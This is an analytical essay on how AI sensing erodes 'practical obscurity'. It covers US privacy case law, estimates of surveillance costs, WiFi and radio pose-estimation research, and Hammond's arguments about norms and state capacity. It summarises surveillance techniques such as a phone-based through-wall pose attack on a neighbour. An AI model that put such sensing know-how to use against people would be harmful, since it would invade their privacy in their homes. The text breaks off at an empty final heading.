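# Ubiquitous AI sensing and the end of practical obscurity

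## Practical obscurity before AI

Practical obscurity protects information that is not secret but takes too much time or money to find, compile or interpret. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank's economist Samuel Hammond argued that AI is making the world "radically less opaque". He wrote that a big enough neural network will extract whatever information a signal carries, at a falling price, and that many signals, such as the WiFi in a room, already exist for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

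The term "practical obscurity" comes from American law. Hammond does not use it, but it fits his argument. The cheap x-ray glasses in his central image remove a difficulty that people had relied on without thinking about it, and nobody has to break a lock or steal a file. Judges and legal scholars had been arguing for decades about how much protection such difficulties give, and whether the law should replace them when they disappear.

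### A criminal record in one place

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the term "practical obscurity" in 1989, in *United States Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The government had used the phrase in arguing against the release of a rap sheet, the FBI's summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI then held rap sheets on more than 24 million people and normally kept each one until its subject turned 80.

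A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee had asked for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that the Pennsylvania Crime Commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and that the company had allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. The FBI released its data on three of the four after they died. For the fourth, Charles Medico, the journalists sought only the parts of his rap sheet that were "matters of public record".

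FOIA exempts law enforcement records if their release could reasonably be expected to cause an unwarranted invasion of someone's privacy. The Court of Appeals found little privacy interest in arrests and convictions because they are public events and courts keep records of them. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven of the nine justices, rejected a "cramped notion of personal privacy". A fact can be private even if other people know it, since almost every fact about a person reaches somebody else at some time. Its privacy depends partly on how far it has spread and how long ago.

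Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in a single place. He reasoned that Congress's spending to prepare, index and maintain the files showed that the same information was not freely available elsewhere; if it had been, nobody would have needed FOIA to get it. State practice supported his view, since forty-seven states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events in them were public record.

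Computers could also store information that people would otherwise have forgotten long before its subject turned 80. Stevens drew here on an earlier case about disciplinary summaries that the Air Force Academy had posted on 40 squadron bulletin boards, usually without names. Many cadets who read them might since have forgotten the person involved, and the Court had treated the risk of later recognition as real.

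The ruling was narrower than this reasoning. Stevens was interpreting a statute, and he noted that privacy under FOIA is a different question from privacy under the Constitution or in a lawsuit for damages. The outcome also depended on FOIA's purpose, which is to show citizens what their government is doing, and Medico's arrests would have shown little about that. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but objected to the majority's blanket rule, giving the example of a candidate for Congress with a five-year-old conviction for tax fraud. The decision also let the FBI keep compiling its files, and police, courts and some banks and licensing officials could still use them, so practical obscurity did not protect people with rap sheets from those users.

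### Obscurity without secrecy

The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger built a general account of surveillance on this idea in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015). They argue that information is safer when it is hard to obtain or understand, because the effort and expense deter people who don't think the result is worth the trouble. Obscurity therefore makes discovery less likely, but not impossible. It will stop a bored acquaintance but may not stop a stalker or a well-funded police force.

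Someone with a secret tries to keep others from knowing it at all, whereas obscure information may be available to anyone who looks or listens. Two friends discussing a divorce in a crowded restaurant can be overheard, but they count on the people at the next table not knowing who they are and not taking notes. Unlike a secret, which ends once it is disclosed, obscurity comes in degrees. A person can lose much of it without any new fact coming out, as when a clerk gathers old court records into one file.

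American courts have had trouble recognizing degrees of privacy, and have often held that what a person exposes to the public or hands to a third party is no longer private. Hartzog and Selinger regard the 1989 decision as the high point of the obscurity argument in court, which later courts echoed only occasionally. In one such case, in New York in 2008, a county executive had created an online "Wall of Shame" with the names and photographs of people arrested for drunk driving. The arrests were public record, but the judge objected to the reach and permanence of publishing them on the internet.

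Hartzog and Selinger list four things that make online information easy to discover and understand: search engines can find it, no password or privacy setting blocks access, it identifies the person, and its meaning is clear. Information that lacks any of these is obscure to some extent. For example, a post under a pseudonym may be easy to find without revealing who wrote it.

Search engines made information much easier to find, but somebody still had to read, listen to or watch it to interpret it. A podcast episode, Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, applies the legal phrase to AI and gives the example of FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. FinCEN receives roughly 4 million of these reports a year and reads almost none. The government can already search them, but most of the people in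 them are still protected by the work of reading them, which a language model can do.

### What watching costs

Let *C* be the monitoring cost (what a government, firm or person must spend to find out what someone is doing), *p* the chance that watching turns up something useful, and *V* what that would be worth to the observer. An observer who weighs these will watch when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. If *C* falls, the observer needs less suspicion to start watching.

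In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He reasoned that following a suspect around the clock for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents and several vehicles, which only an unusually important investigation could have justified. Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) used the case as the starting point for *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, which estimated the cost of several ways of following a suspect.

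"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) puts the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour, based on about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits and 2,600 working hours. Covert pursuit by car requires five cars to cover every direction the suspect might take, each with one agent and running costs of about $5 an hour. A radio beeper hidden in the suspect's vehicle reduces this to one car with two agents. With a GPS tracker, no one has to follow the suspect. Agents spend a total of four hours fitting and removing it, and the service fee is about $40 a month. Phone companies also sold location data to the police at set rates, and Sprint charged the least.

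| Method | Cost over 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Beeper, one car | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

Suppose, for illustration, that useful evidence in some type of case is worth $200,000 to the police. Following a suspect with five cars is then worthwhile only if the chance of finding such evidence is above 92%. The threshold falls to about 35% with the beeper, 0.12% with the GPS tracker and about 0.015% with phone data. If the police think a man is 1% likely to be involved, he is not worth following with the cars or the beeper, but he is worth tracking by GPS, even though he has done nothing differently.

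A million dollars pays for a month of following five people with five cars each, or a month of tracking about 33,000 people through their phones.

These figures exclude the price of equipment and, more importantly, the cost of reviewing the data. An agent who spent one hour on each month-long trace would add $50, more than Sprint's fee. Reviewing the traces of 33,000 people would take one agent over twelve years of working time and cost more than the whole million-dollar budget. Once collection is this cheap, interpretation becomes the main expense, and a program that reads the traces removes most of what is left of *C*.

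Bankston and Soltani wanted courts to use such estimates. Under their proposed rule of thumb for the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of the same surveillance to a tenth or less. The rule matches the cases they discuss. The Supreme Court allowed beeper tracking on public roads in 1983, and tracking someone with a beeper costs somewhat more than a third as much as following them with five cars. GPS tracking, which five justices thought went too far in *Jones*, costs about one three-hundredth as much as beeper tracking.

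They concede that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. The choice of baseline seems a harder problem, and a neglected one in cost-based tests generally. They compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, so a series of smaller savings, each less than tenfold, might never trigger the rule unless a court grouped them together.

### Kyllo and the spread of devices

In *Jones* the police watched a car on public roads. The law protects the inside of a home far more strongly, and the leading case on sensing it from outside is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). A federal agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under high-intensity lamps in his home in Florence, Oregon. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, the agent and another man pointed a thermal imager at the house from a car across the street. The scan took a few minutes and showed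 that the garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the house and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. Agents used the scan, some tips and Kyllo's utility bills to obtain a warrant, and they found more than 100 plants.

The Court decided by five votes to four that the scan was itself a search, which in a home normally requires a warrant. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's test, the police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn something about the interior of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by physically entering, "at least where (as here)" the technology is not "in general public use".

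The four dissenters, led by Stevens, thought the agents had only drawn an inference from heat that had already left the building. Scalia answered that measuring the heat was itself the search, regardless of what the agents inferred from it. Radar that works through walls also produces data that someone must analyse, and the Justice Department was already developing such systems. Scalia's answer matters for any method that reconstructs events indoors from signals that reach the street.

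The phrase "general public use" is the weak point. If the protection applies only to uncommon devices, the police may use a device without a warrant once enough people own it. Stevens called the criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He also doubted that the imager was rare even then. Manufacturers had made close to a thousand units of that model and 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor, and anyone could rent one from half a dozen national companies. The majority gave no number at which use becomes general.

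The worry has a precedent in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), where the Court held that police could look into a fenced yard from an aircraft at 1,000 feet without a warrant, partly because private and commercial flights had become routine. Scalia cited the case and accepted that aviation had exposed once-private parts of a property to view.

*Kyllo* can also be read as not requiring protection to shrink as devices become common. The words "at least" mean that the rule certainly covers devices not in general public use, but they leave open whether it covers common ones. In a footnote, Scalia wrote that public use "may be a factor", attributed that idea to *Ciraolo*, and declined to reexamine it because thermal imaging was plainly not routine. His aims also had little to do with how rare a device is, and a rule that weakened as a device became common would serve none of them. He wanted to preserve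 the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, to draw a firm and bright line at the entrance to the house, and to avoid leaving homeowners "at the mercy of advancing technology".

The opinion's reasoning better supports the view that *Kyllo* still applies once a device is common, but it does not settle the matter. When Scalia restated the holding at the end, he repeated the condition that the device not be in general public use. A court faced with a common device could therefore follow *Ciraolo* or the stated purpose of *Kyllo*. Either way, the case restrains only the government, so a neighbour who rented the same imager and pointed it at Kyllo's garage would not have violated the Fourth Amendment.

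## Estimating body pose from WiFi, 2018 to 2026

The thermal imager in *Kyllo* showed only that part of a house was warmer than the rest. WiFi sensing, which infers what is happening in a space from how people and objects alter WiFi signals, can reveal much more. Its most demanding form is pose estimation, which computes the position of a person's joints or body surface from sensor data. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers produced recognisable human figures from radio signals alone, sometimes through a wall. Most of their systems do far worse in rooms absent from their training data, which limits how much easier they make it to watch people at home.

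### How a body changes a radio signal

A WiFi signal reaches the receiver by many routes. Part of it travels straight from the transmitter, and the rest first bounces off walls, furniture and people. The copies arrive at slightly different times, so some reinforce each other and others partly cancel. When someone raises an arm, the reflections from the arm travel a different distance, which changes the combined signal.

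WiFi devices measure this total anyway, because it helps them communicate. They split a channel into many narrow frequencies, and channel state information (CSI) is the receiver's measurement of how the journey weakened and delayed each one. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CSIPose*, write the value at frequency *f* and time *t* as a sum over all the paths:

H(f, t) = Σₖ aₖ(t) · e^(−2πi f τₖ(t))

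Here aₖ is the strength that remains on path *k* and τₖ is the travel time along it. The result has an amplitude (how strong the signal is) and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle). At 5 GHz a wave is about 6 cm long. If a hand moves 1.5 cm directly away from both devices, its reflection travels 3 cm further. That is half a wavelength, enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation.

CSI therefore responds to very small movements but does not show where they happened. A camera pixel corresponds to one direction in the scene, whereas each CSI value combines reflections from the whole room. *Person in WiFi* (2019), an early attempt to recover body outlines from ordinary WiFi equipment, calls the task "severely ill-posed", because many arrangements of bodies and furniture could produce the same measurements.

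### Why timing the echoes is not enough

Radar locates things by timing their echoes. It can tell two echoes apart only if they arrive at sufficiently different times, and the smallest gap it can detect depends on the bandwidth *B*, the range of frequencies in the signal. Since the signal has to go out and come back, two objects must differ in distance by at least

ΔR = c / 2B

where *c* is the speed of light. With the 40 MHz of a typical WiFi channel, this is 3.75 metres. An arm and a torso merge into one echo, and so do two people at the same table.

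The formula also explains why specialised radar does better. *DensePose From WiFi* (Geng, Huang and De la Torre, 2023) describes an earlier radar that swept from 5.56 to 7.25 GHz. Its bandwidth was therefore 1.69 GHz, and its resolution was 8.8 cm, almost exactly what the formula gives. Locating a single object is easier than separating two, but the paper puts the accuracy of conventional WiFi methods at only about half a metre, and those methods locate only the object's centre.

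A neural network instead learns which poses tend to go with which radio measurements. It is trained on measurements paired with the correct poses, which usually come from a synchronised camera. Arms have a fairly fixed length and attach at the shoulders, and people indoors mostly stand, sit or walk. These regularities exclude most of the poses that the signal alone would allow. The output is a likely pose given the training examples, so it can include a complete hand even when the signal held almost no information about the hand.

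### RF-Pose: through a wall with a special radio

*Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented RF-Pose, an MIT system that draws stick figures of people on the other side of a wall. It uses frequencies in the WiFi range, which pass through walls, but it sends them from a purpose-built radio instead of a WiFi device. The radio sweeps across a wide band at a thousandth of WiFi's power and has two antenna arrays, one horizontal and one vertical. It separates echoes that differ by about 10 cm in depth and 15 degrees in direction. The picture is coarse, since 15 degrees spans about 1.3 metres at a distance of five metres.

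At these wavelengths the body also reflects like a mirror. A forearm at the wrong angle reflects the signal away from the radio and is missing from that moment's data. RF-Pose therefore takes 3.3 seconds of signal at a time as input, during which most limbs turn towards the radio at some point.

For training, the team attached a web camera to the radio and ran the video through OpenPose, a program that marks joints in ordinary images. The network learned to reproduce OpenPose's output from the radio signal alone. The team recorded more than 50 hours in 50 places, including offices, a cafeteria and stairwells, and used different places for training and testing. For the through-wall test, they set up eight cameras to establish where the hidden people were.

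They scored the results by average precision (AP), a standard measure in computer vision that runs from 0 to 100. Each predicted figure counts as correct if it matches the true one closely enough. AP combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real people that the system finds, averaged over ten thresholds for a match, from loose to strict. A system that finds everyone but places them roughly will do well only at the loose thresholds.

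RF-Pose scored 62.4 when people were in plain view, against 68.8 for OpenPose. Through a wall it scored 58.1, although it had never trained on a through-wall example. A camera on the same side of the wall as the radio could not see the people at all. Zhao and colleagues explain that a wall weakens the signal but preserves its structure, so a person behind the wall resembles a person in front of it. Metal cabinets made the system fail, as did people standing close together, and its range was about 12 metres. The moving stick figures also kept enough personal traits for a classifier to pick the right person out of 100 walkers more than 83% of the time.

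This is strong evidence about radio, since the tests took place in new locations and people labelled the test images by hand. It is weaker evidence for Hammond's claim about signals already present, because no household owned such a radio.

### DensePose From WiFi

*Dense Human Pose Estimation From WiFi*, Geng's 2022 master's thesis, first described the Carnegie Mellon work, which uses ordinary WiFi. Hammond drew on the later paper in his 2023 essays. Geng and colleagues estimate that two three-antenna routers, at about $30 each, would be enough.

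Three antennas transmit and three receive, which makes nine pairs. The system measures the signal between each pair at 30 frequencies, 100 times a second. The matching video has 20 frames a second, so five samples go with each frame, and the network receives 9 × 30 × 5 = 1,350 amplitudes and 1,350 phases per frame.

The phases need cleaning first. The raw values always lie between −π and π, so a steadily rising phase appears to jump back whenever it reaches the limit. The program adds or subtracts 2π to restore a continuous curve, filters out stray values, and subtracts a straight line fitted across the 30 frequencies. Many earlier systems had discarded the phase. Keeping it raised the AP for finding people only slightly, from 39.5 to 40.3.

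The next stage turns these numbers into something like an image. The network first mixes all the values together, because neighbouring antenna pairs do not correspond to neighbouring places in the room. It then rearranges the result into a 24 × 24 grid and enlarges it to 720 × 1,280 points with three channels, the format of a colour video frame. Image-processing software can process this map, although a person would not recognise a room in it.

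That software is a modified version of DensePose, a vision system that matches each visible part of a person to a point on a standard model of the body surface, divided into 24 regions. A second branch of the network locates 17 key points, such as the joints, and keeps the estimated surface close to them. The labels also came from existing vision programs, which processed the video and whose output the researchers treated as correct. They trained the WiFi network to imitate the internal features of a camera network that processed the same moment, which shortened training by about a fifth.

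The data came from *Person in WiFi*, which recorded eight people in 16 layouts (arrangements of transmitters, receivers and furniture). Six of the layouts were in a laboratory office and ten in a classroom, and each recording included one to five people. In the first test the researchers trained on a random 80% of the frames from all 16 layouts and tested on the rest. In the second they trained on 15 layouts and tested on the remaining one.

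| Average precision | WiFi | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people, known layouts | 43.5 | 84.7 |
| Finding people, unseen layout | 27.3 | 60.6 |
| Body surface, known layouts | 45.3 | 81.8 |
| Body surface, unseen layout | 25.4 | 60.2 |

The person-detection scores measure how well a predicted rectangle fits around each person, so they can't be compared with RF-Pose's scores, which measure joints. In known layouts, the WiFi system scored 87.2 at the loosest threshold and 44.6 at a stricter one. It usually found people's rough locations and handled torsos better than limbs. In the unseen layout, the score at the loosest threshold fell to 51.8.

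The comparison is rough, with biases that could favor either system. A closely related camera model produced the labels, which favored the camera system. The WiFi system probably had an advantage in known layouts, since a random split of continuous video can put nearly identical frames in the training and test sets. The unseen layout was also an easy one to generalize to, because it was in the same classroom as nine of the training layouts. WiFi still scored only about half as much as images in known layouts and less than half in the unseen one, though Geng and colleagues write in their abstract of "comparable performance to image-based approaches".

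The system tended to produce wrong body parts for poses that were rare in the training data. It also struggled with three or more people at once, because every measurement mixes them together. Its developers expected more varied training data to solve both problems.

People often cite the paper as proof that WiFi can see through walls, but it reports no through-wall test. It presents the method as a way to protect privacy, arguing that most people dislike cameras at home and that WiFi could watch over elderly residents without recording images, or "identify suspicious behaviors at home". This is reasonable where the alternative is a camera. But in a bedroom or bathroom where nobody would have accepted a camera, a WiFi sensor reduces the occupants' privacy.

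### Through a wall with a phone

Gu and colleagues treated the same ability as an attack. They imagined someone spying on a neighbour without access to the neighbour's network or any special equipment. Their detector was an LG Nexus 5 smartphone, which picked up the transmissions of a WiFi camera in the next room through 20 cm of concrete. The attacker trains the system in his own rooms and then uses it on the neighbour's.

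Ten volunteers performed eight set poses, four still and four moving, such as raising and lowering an arm. The researchers counted a skeleton as correct if its points were on average within 50 pixels of those from a camera. By this measure, the system got 93% of the moving poses and 83% of the still ones right in the two rooms where it was trained, and did equally well in two other rooms with similar dimensions and walls. In larger discussion rooms, the figure for moving poses fell to 55%. Accuracy also varied with the volunteer's position. For one arm movement, it was around 90% at two spots in the room and about 35% at two others.

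The experiment shows that ordinary devices can leak information about posture through a solid wall. However, it used only eight poses, so a system could draw a nearly correct skeleton just by recognising the pose, which is much easier than tracking someone who moves freely.

### The problem of unseen layouts

*Breaking Coordinate Overfitting* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) offers an explanation for why these systems fail in new places. CSI depends on where the devices and furniture stand as well as on the body, while the camera labels depend only on the body. A network trained on such pairs can't separate out the part of the signal that comes from the router's position, so it memorises the layout along with the movements. When someone moves the router, the memorised layout is no longer correct.

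Their remedy, PerceptAlign, gives the network the measured positions of the transmitter and receivers as an extra input. The user obtains these positions by placing two printed checkerboards in the room and photographing them, which takes less than five minutes. The team recorded 21 people performing 18 actions and retrained two earlier systems, Person-in-WiFi 3D and DT-Pose, on the same data. The table gives the average distance in millimetres between each joint's estimated position and its position according to the cameras.

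| What changed after training | Person-in-WiFi 3D | DT-Pose | PerceptAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 221 | 157 | 137 |
| The person | 267 | 261 | 145 |
| The device layout | 649 | 583 | 170 |
| The room and the layout | 717 | 571 | 182 |
| Further test: workstation room | 771 | 640 | 222 |
| Further test: corridor | 838 | 694 | 317 |

An error of 600 mm, roughly the length of an arm, makes a skeleton useless. With an error of 170 mm, about the length of a hand, a viewer can still tell whether someone is standing, squatting or reaching out. The improvement comes from the measured positions, since without them PerceptAlign's own network erred by 687 mm in a new layout.

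PerceptAlign thus removes most of the error caused by moving the devices, provided that somebody measures their positions. Measurement errors of a few centimetres did little harm, but accuracy dropped clearly once they exceeded about ten centimetres, and errors of a metre removed almost all of the advantage. Results from the two further rooms show that unfamiliar surroundings remain a problem even with good measurements. Jia and colleagues also tested only one person at a time, so they did not address the difficulty that Geng and colleagues had with groups.

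The need for measurement makes monitoring harder for some watchers than for others. A resident or an installer can easily photograph two checkerboards, but a neighbour or a police officer outside cannot. Anyone who can get in to do it could leave a hidden camera instead.

Two systems from July 2026 do not use the measurements. In *WiFi-JEPA*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to predict the signals at some antennas from those at the others. The training signals were unlabelled, and some came from simulated rooms with moving spheres and cubes. In rooms used in training, the error was 77 mm for one person, 96 mm for two and 111 mm for three, so groups are less of an obstacle than they were in 2022. When the researchers left each of their three locations out of training in turn, the average error rose to 324 mm, which was still about half that of Person-in-WiFi 3D.

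Hou and Ohtsuki (2026), in *RePos*, use one network to estimate the pose relative to the pelvis and another to estimate where in the room the pelvis is. They trained on three rooms and tested in a fourth, where the total error was between 254 and 296 mm depending on the activities. Most of the error came from misplacing the whole person. The second network in effect kept placing people where they had stood during training. People's average position in the data's coordinates shifted by 278 mm between the training rooms and the new one, but the average prediction moved by only 13 mm.

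The relative pose carried over much better, with an average error of 119 mm across all activities. The hips were off by only 28 mm, which is unsurprising for joints next to the pelvis, but the wrists were off by about 330 mm. In an unfamiliar room, then, the system can follow a person's general posture but not what the hands are doing.

Training on some data from the new room reduces the error. Kim and colleagues reduced the average error in their held-out locations to 171 mm by training on 10% of the labelled recordings from each. But such labels normally come from cameras, so someone would first have to film people in the room.

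## Hammond's 2023 argument about norms and the state

WiFi pose estimation still works best in rooms that someone has measured or filmed beforehand. Hammond asked what a society would do once such limits were gone. In his first essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap, ordinary-looking glasses that see through walls and clothes. The glasses also work on old photographs and videos, so covering up now does not protect people in images that already exist. They would do some good, since a wearer might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid and catch the cancer early.

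Hammond lists three possible responses. People could change their norms, even embracing nudism. They could adapt physically, with lead underwear and impenetrable walls. Or the government could ban or tightly regulate the glasses, which would require inspections and punishments.

### Why people would not just leave the glasses off

Hammond rejects the idea that everyone might voluntarily avoid the glasses, or use them only for good purposes. He sees a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it. He gives no numbers, but a small example shows the logic. Suppose that wearing the glasses is worth 2 to the wearer and being seen costs 3. Anna's results then depend on what Ben does:

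| | Ben leaves them off | Ben wears them |
|---|---|---|
| Anna leaves them off | 0 | −3 |
| Anna wears them | 2 | −1 |

Anna gains 2 by wearing the glasses, whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so both wear them and end at −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither did. Promising not to wear them does not help, because each would still gain 2 by breaking the promise.

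A ban works if the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the size of the penalty) exceeds 2. If inspectors catch half of all wearers, a penalty of 5 is enough. If they catch one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 200, which is 67 times the harm of looking. Hammond's glasses are nearly undetectable, so the government would have to threaten absurd punishments or search people constantly. Constant searching would bring back much of the intrusion the ban was supposed to stop.

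WiFi sensing raises the same problem. The phone that Gu and colleagues used to detect poses through concrete only received signals that a camera was already transmitting, so the people next door would have had nothing to notice. A regulator can deal more easily with a company such as Comcast, which openly offers motion sensing through its home routers.

The other two responses are a shift in norms and physical shielding. If norms shift until being seen lowers a person's payoff by only 1, both people wear the glasses and each ends at +1, better off than before the invention. Shielding is less promising. Being seen lowers Anna's payoff by 3, so she will buy a perfect shield at any price below that. Once Ben has one too, the glasses reveal nothing to either of them, and each has lost the price of the shield. At a price of 2, both end at −2, worse than if neither had bought one. Physical adaptation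 therefore helps everyone only if it is cheap, and Hammond hopes that faster work on defensive AI will make it so.

In the game, people are strangers who meet once. Neighbours and colleagues meet repeatedly and can punish someone who breaks an agreement, so restraint might last longer among them, but they too would have to find out who had worn the glasses.

### How good the signals are

Hammond calls the glasses "barely a metaphor" and points to DensePose From WiFi, although that paper reports no through-wall test. He adds that AI turns a person's gait into a fingerprint, a microphone into a key logger (a tool that records what someone types) and a snapshot of a face into a "> 93% accurate polygraph test".

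The RF-Pose experiment somewhat supports the claim about gait, since a classifier could usually recognise one walker among 100 from the stick figures. That would often be enough to tell which member of a household is at home. Singling out one person among millions, as a fingerprint has to, is far harder.

Even if the 93% figure for lie detection is accurate, most of the people a detector flags will be honest when liars are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 airport passengers lie to a security officer, and that the detector is right about 93% of liars and 93% of honest people. It flags 93 of the liars, but also 693 of the 9,900 honest passengers, so only about 12% of the people it flags have lied. In his second essay, Hammond imagines a detector that is 99.999% reliable, which would flag practically no honest passengers, and suggests that it would make "innocent until proven guilty" obsolete.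 Engineers would have to reduce the error rate by a factor of 7,000 to get from 93% to that level.

A poor detector could still spread, because its mistakes may not hurt the people who use it. An employer with hundreds of applicants for one job loses little by turning away honest ones.

### Rules set by a few people

Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare because most people are not sociopaths. He thinks it will still affect everyone through what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the minority rule, in which a small group whose needs or behaviour others cannot ignore sets the rules for everyone. For example, many shared spaces ban peanuts, although fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy.

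The more people a place admits, the more likely it is that at least one of them would misuse a device. If one visitor in 1,000 would do so, a shop with 50 customers a day has about a 5% chance of admitting such a person on a given day, while an arena with 5,000 visitors has a chance of more than 99%. The arena's owner therefore has a reason to check everyone, even though nearly all visitors are harmless.

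Hammond's main example is airport security after September 2001, when 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. An anthrax attack and an attempted shoe bombing followed within months. The United States used all three of his responses at once. It fortified its airports and borders, expanded surveillance under the Patriot Act, and grew used to the new routines. He believes the country overreacted. He notes that fear of flying may have caused 1,600 additional road deaths in the following year, and that the security measures outlasted the fear.

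This is good evidence that a rare danger can produce lasting surveillance, but not that the surveillance was justified. Airports are also unusually easy to control, because one operator runs the building and travellers who object can only travel another way. Hammond recognises that in most other shared places, people rely on one another's goodwill. He expects AI to undermine that reliance, so that more of these places become, like airports, a "surveillance state in miniature". AI might also replace the queue and the pat-down with a camera that assesses each passenger's face and posture, making the checks less visible and giving people fewer occasions to object.

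### Getting used to being watched

Hammond's glasses arrive overnight and everyone knows what they can do, so a society that responds with new norms at least has the chance to discuss them. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) describe a slower process that nobody chooses. A "nick" is a use of technology that exposes a little more about people but carries little immediate risk, such as a camera in a doorbell or a sensor in a watch. They contrast it with a "chop", which creates a serious and immediate risk.

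Lawmakers and judges respond to some large intrusions on privacy ("chops") but nearly always allow small ones ("nicks"). They look for a concrete harm, which a single nick seldom causes. They also readily treat people as having consented, and they consider each intrusion separately rather than cumulatively. American privacy law often protects only what people can reasonably expect to keep private, so its protection shrinks as people get used to the devices and expect less privacy. The "general public use" condition in *Kyllo* could have a similar effect.

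In the game with the glasses, a change of norms looked like the best outcome because it reduced the loss from being seen from 3 to 1. The theory of nicks gives reason to doubt the lower number, since people may stop objecting out of resignation while the harm stays the same. For example, a stalker can do as much harm with a record of someone's movements after the victim has stopped worrying about such records.

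New norms make exposure safer only if they change what observers do with the information. In the United States, acceptance of gay people grew as more of them became visible, but the same visibility is dangerous in a country that punishes homosexuality. A society can also require people to ignore what they know, as anti-discrimination law does when it forbids employers to act on an applicant's race. The information remains available under such a rule, but to enforce it, someone has to establish why an applicant was rejected.

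Critics once called CCTV the death of privacy, and it is now ordinary, which supports Hartzog and colleagues on cameras. Their conclusion that "we are on track to tolerate everything" goes much further. They mention public resistance to licence plate readers, although they expect it to fade. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that courts strengthen Fourth Amendment protection when a new tool gives the police too much power, and the *Jones* decision on GPS tracking fits his view. Hartzog and colleagues answer that courts cannot restore an old balance if people's expectations keep falling. They want lawmakers to consider effects on whole groups, regulate the design of devices and ban some practices outright. Those remedies again depend on a government that can find violations.

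### Monitoring costs and the size of the state

In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond considers how AI will affect governments themselves. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm, which holds that companies often do better to employ and supervise people directly because contractors are hard to monitor. Hammond argues that governments face similar costs, which help determine how large a government can usefully become. If AI makes monitoring cheap, bureaucracies would in effect get x-ray glasses of their own.

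His evidence is the growth of the US federal government, which Mastrorocco and Teso measured in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (2023). The two economists digitised 15,801 pages of the Official Register, a list of federal employees that the government published every two years. They left out the military, the courts and the post office. The remaining workforce grew from 917 people in 1817 to about 80,000 in 1905.

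Early in the century, officials far from Washington were hard to supervise. Inspectors visited each branch of the Land Office about once a year, and some customs collectors undervalued imports to attract ships and collect more fees. Political leaders therefore appointed people they trusted personally, which limited the number of candidates. Railroads let supervisors reach distant offices much sooner. But they also made places richer, which gave the government more to tax there, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the two effects.

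In *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, the later journal version, Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) isolate the effect of travel time to Washington by comparing counties with similar local track and market access but different changes in that travel time. For example, neither Medina nor Adams County in Ohio gained any track between 1840 and 1860, and their market access improved equally. But construction elsewhere cut travel time to Washington by 20% in Medina during the 1840s and by only 4% in Adams. In the 1850s, travel time fell more in Adams.

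Faster travel increased the chance that a county had any federal employees. The average reduction in travel time between 1850 and 1870, roughly 40%, made a federal presence about 19% more likely. If travel times had not fallen since 1820, about 404 fewer counties would have had a federal presence at the start of the twentieth century, a drop of 24%. Faster travel to New York, Chicago or six other large cities made no difference, which suggests that the effect came from the connection to the seat of government.

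Other results suggest that supervision was a cause. The effect appeared among managers and clerks, whose work is hard to check, but not among labourers and other non-clerical workers. It was strong in the tax bureaus, where officials had the most opportunity for corruption. Managers and clerks also kept their jobs longer in counties closer to Washington by rail, and fewer employees there shared a surname with a colleague. After the Civil War, the government employed more people born in the South in these counties, though it had less reason to trust them. Mastrorocco and Teso accept that faster travel probably also helped officials in Washington solve local problems, which would have encouraged expansion even if the staff had been honest.

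The study supports Hammond's general point better than his application of it to AI. Washington was monitoring its own employees, whereas his x-ray glasses would let the government see into the rest of society. A well-supervised tax collector presumably finds out more about taxpayers, but the economists did not measure that. The telegraph, like AI, carried information without moving people. In their 2023 version, Mastrorocco and Teso found that more telegraph stations did not make a federal presence in a county more likely, though existing offices had more clerks and lower turnover. Their telegraph data went only up to 1852, so this is weak evidence against Hammond, but his essay presents both the railroad and the telegraph as drivers of bureaucratic growth, and only the railroad clearly extended the government's reach.

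### Why a liberal state might weaken anyway

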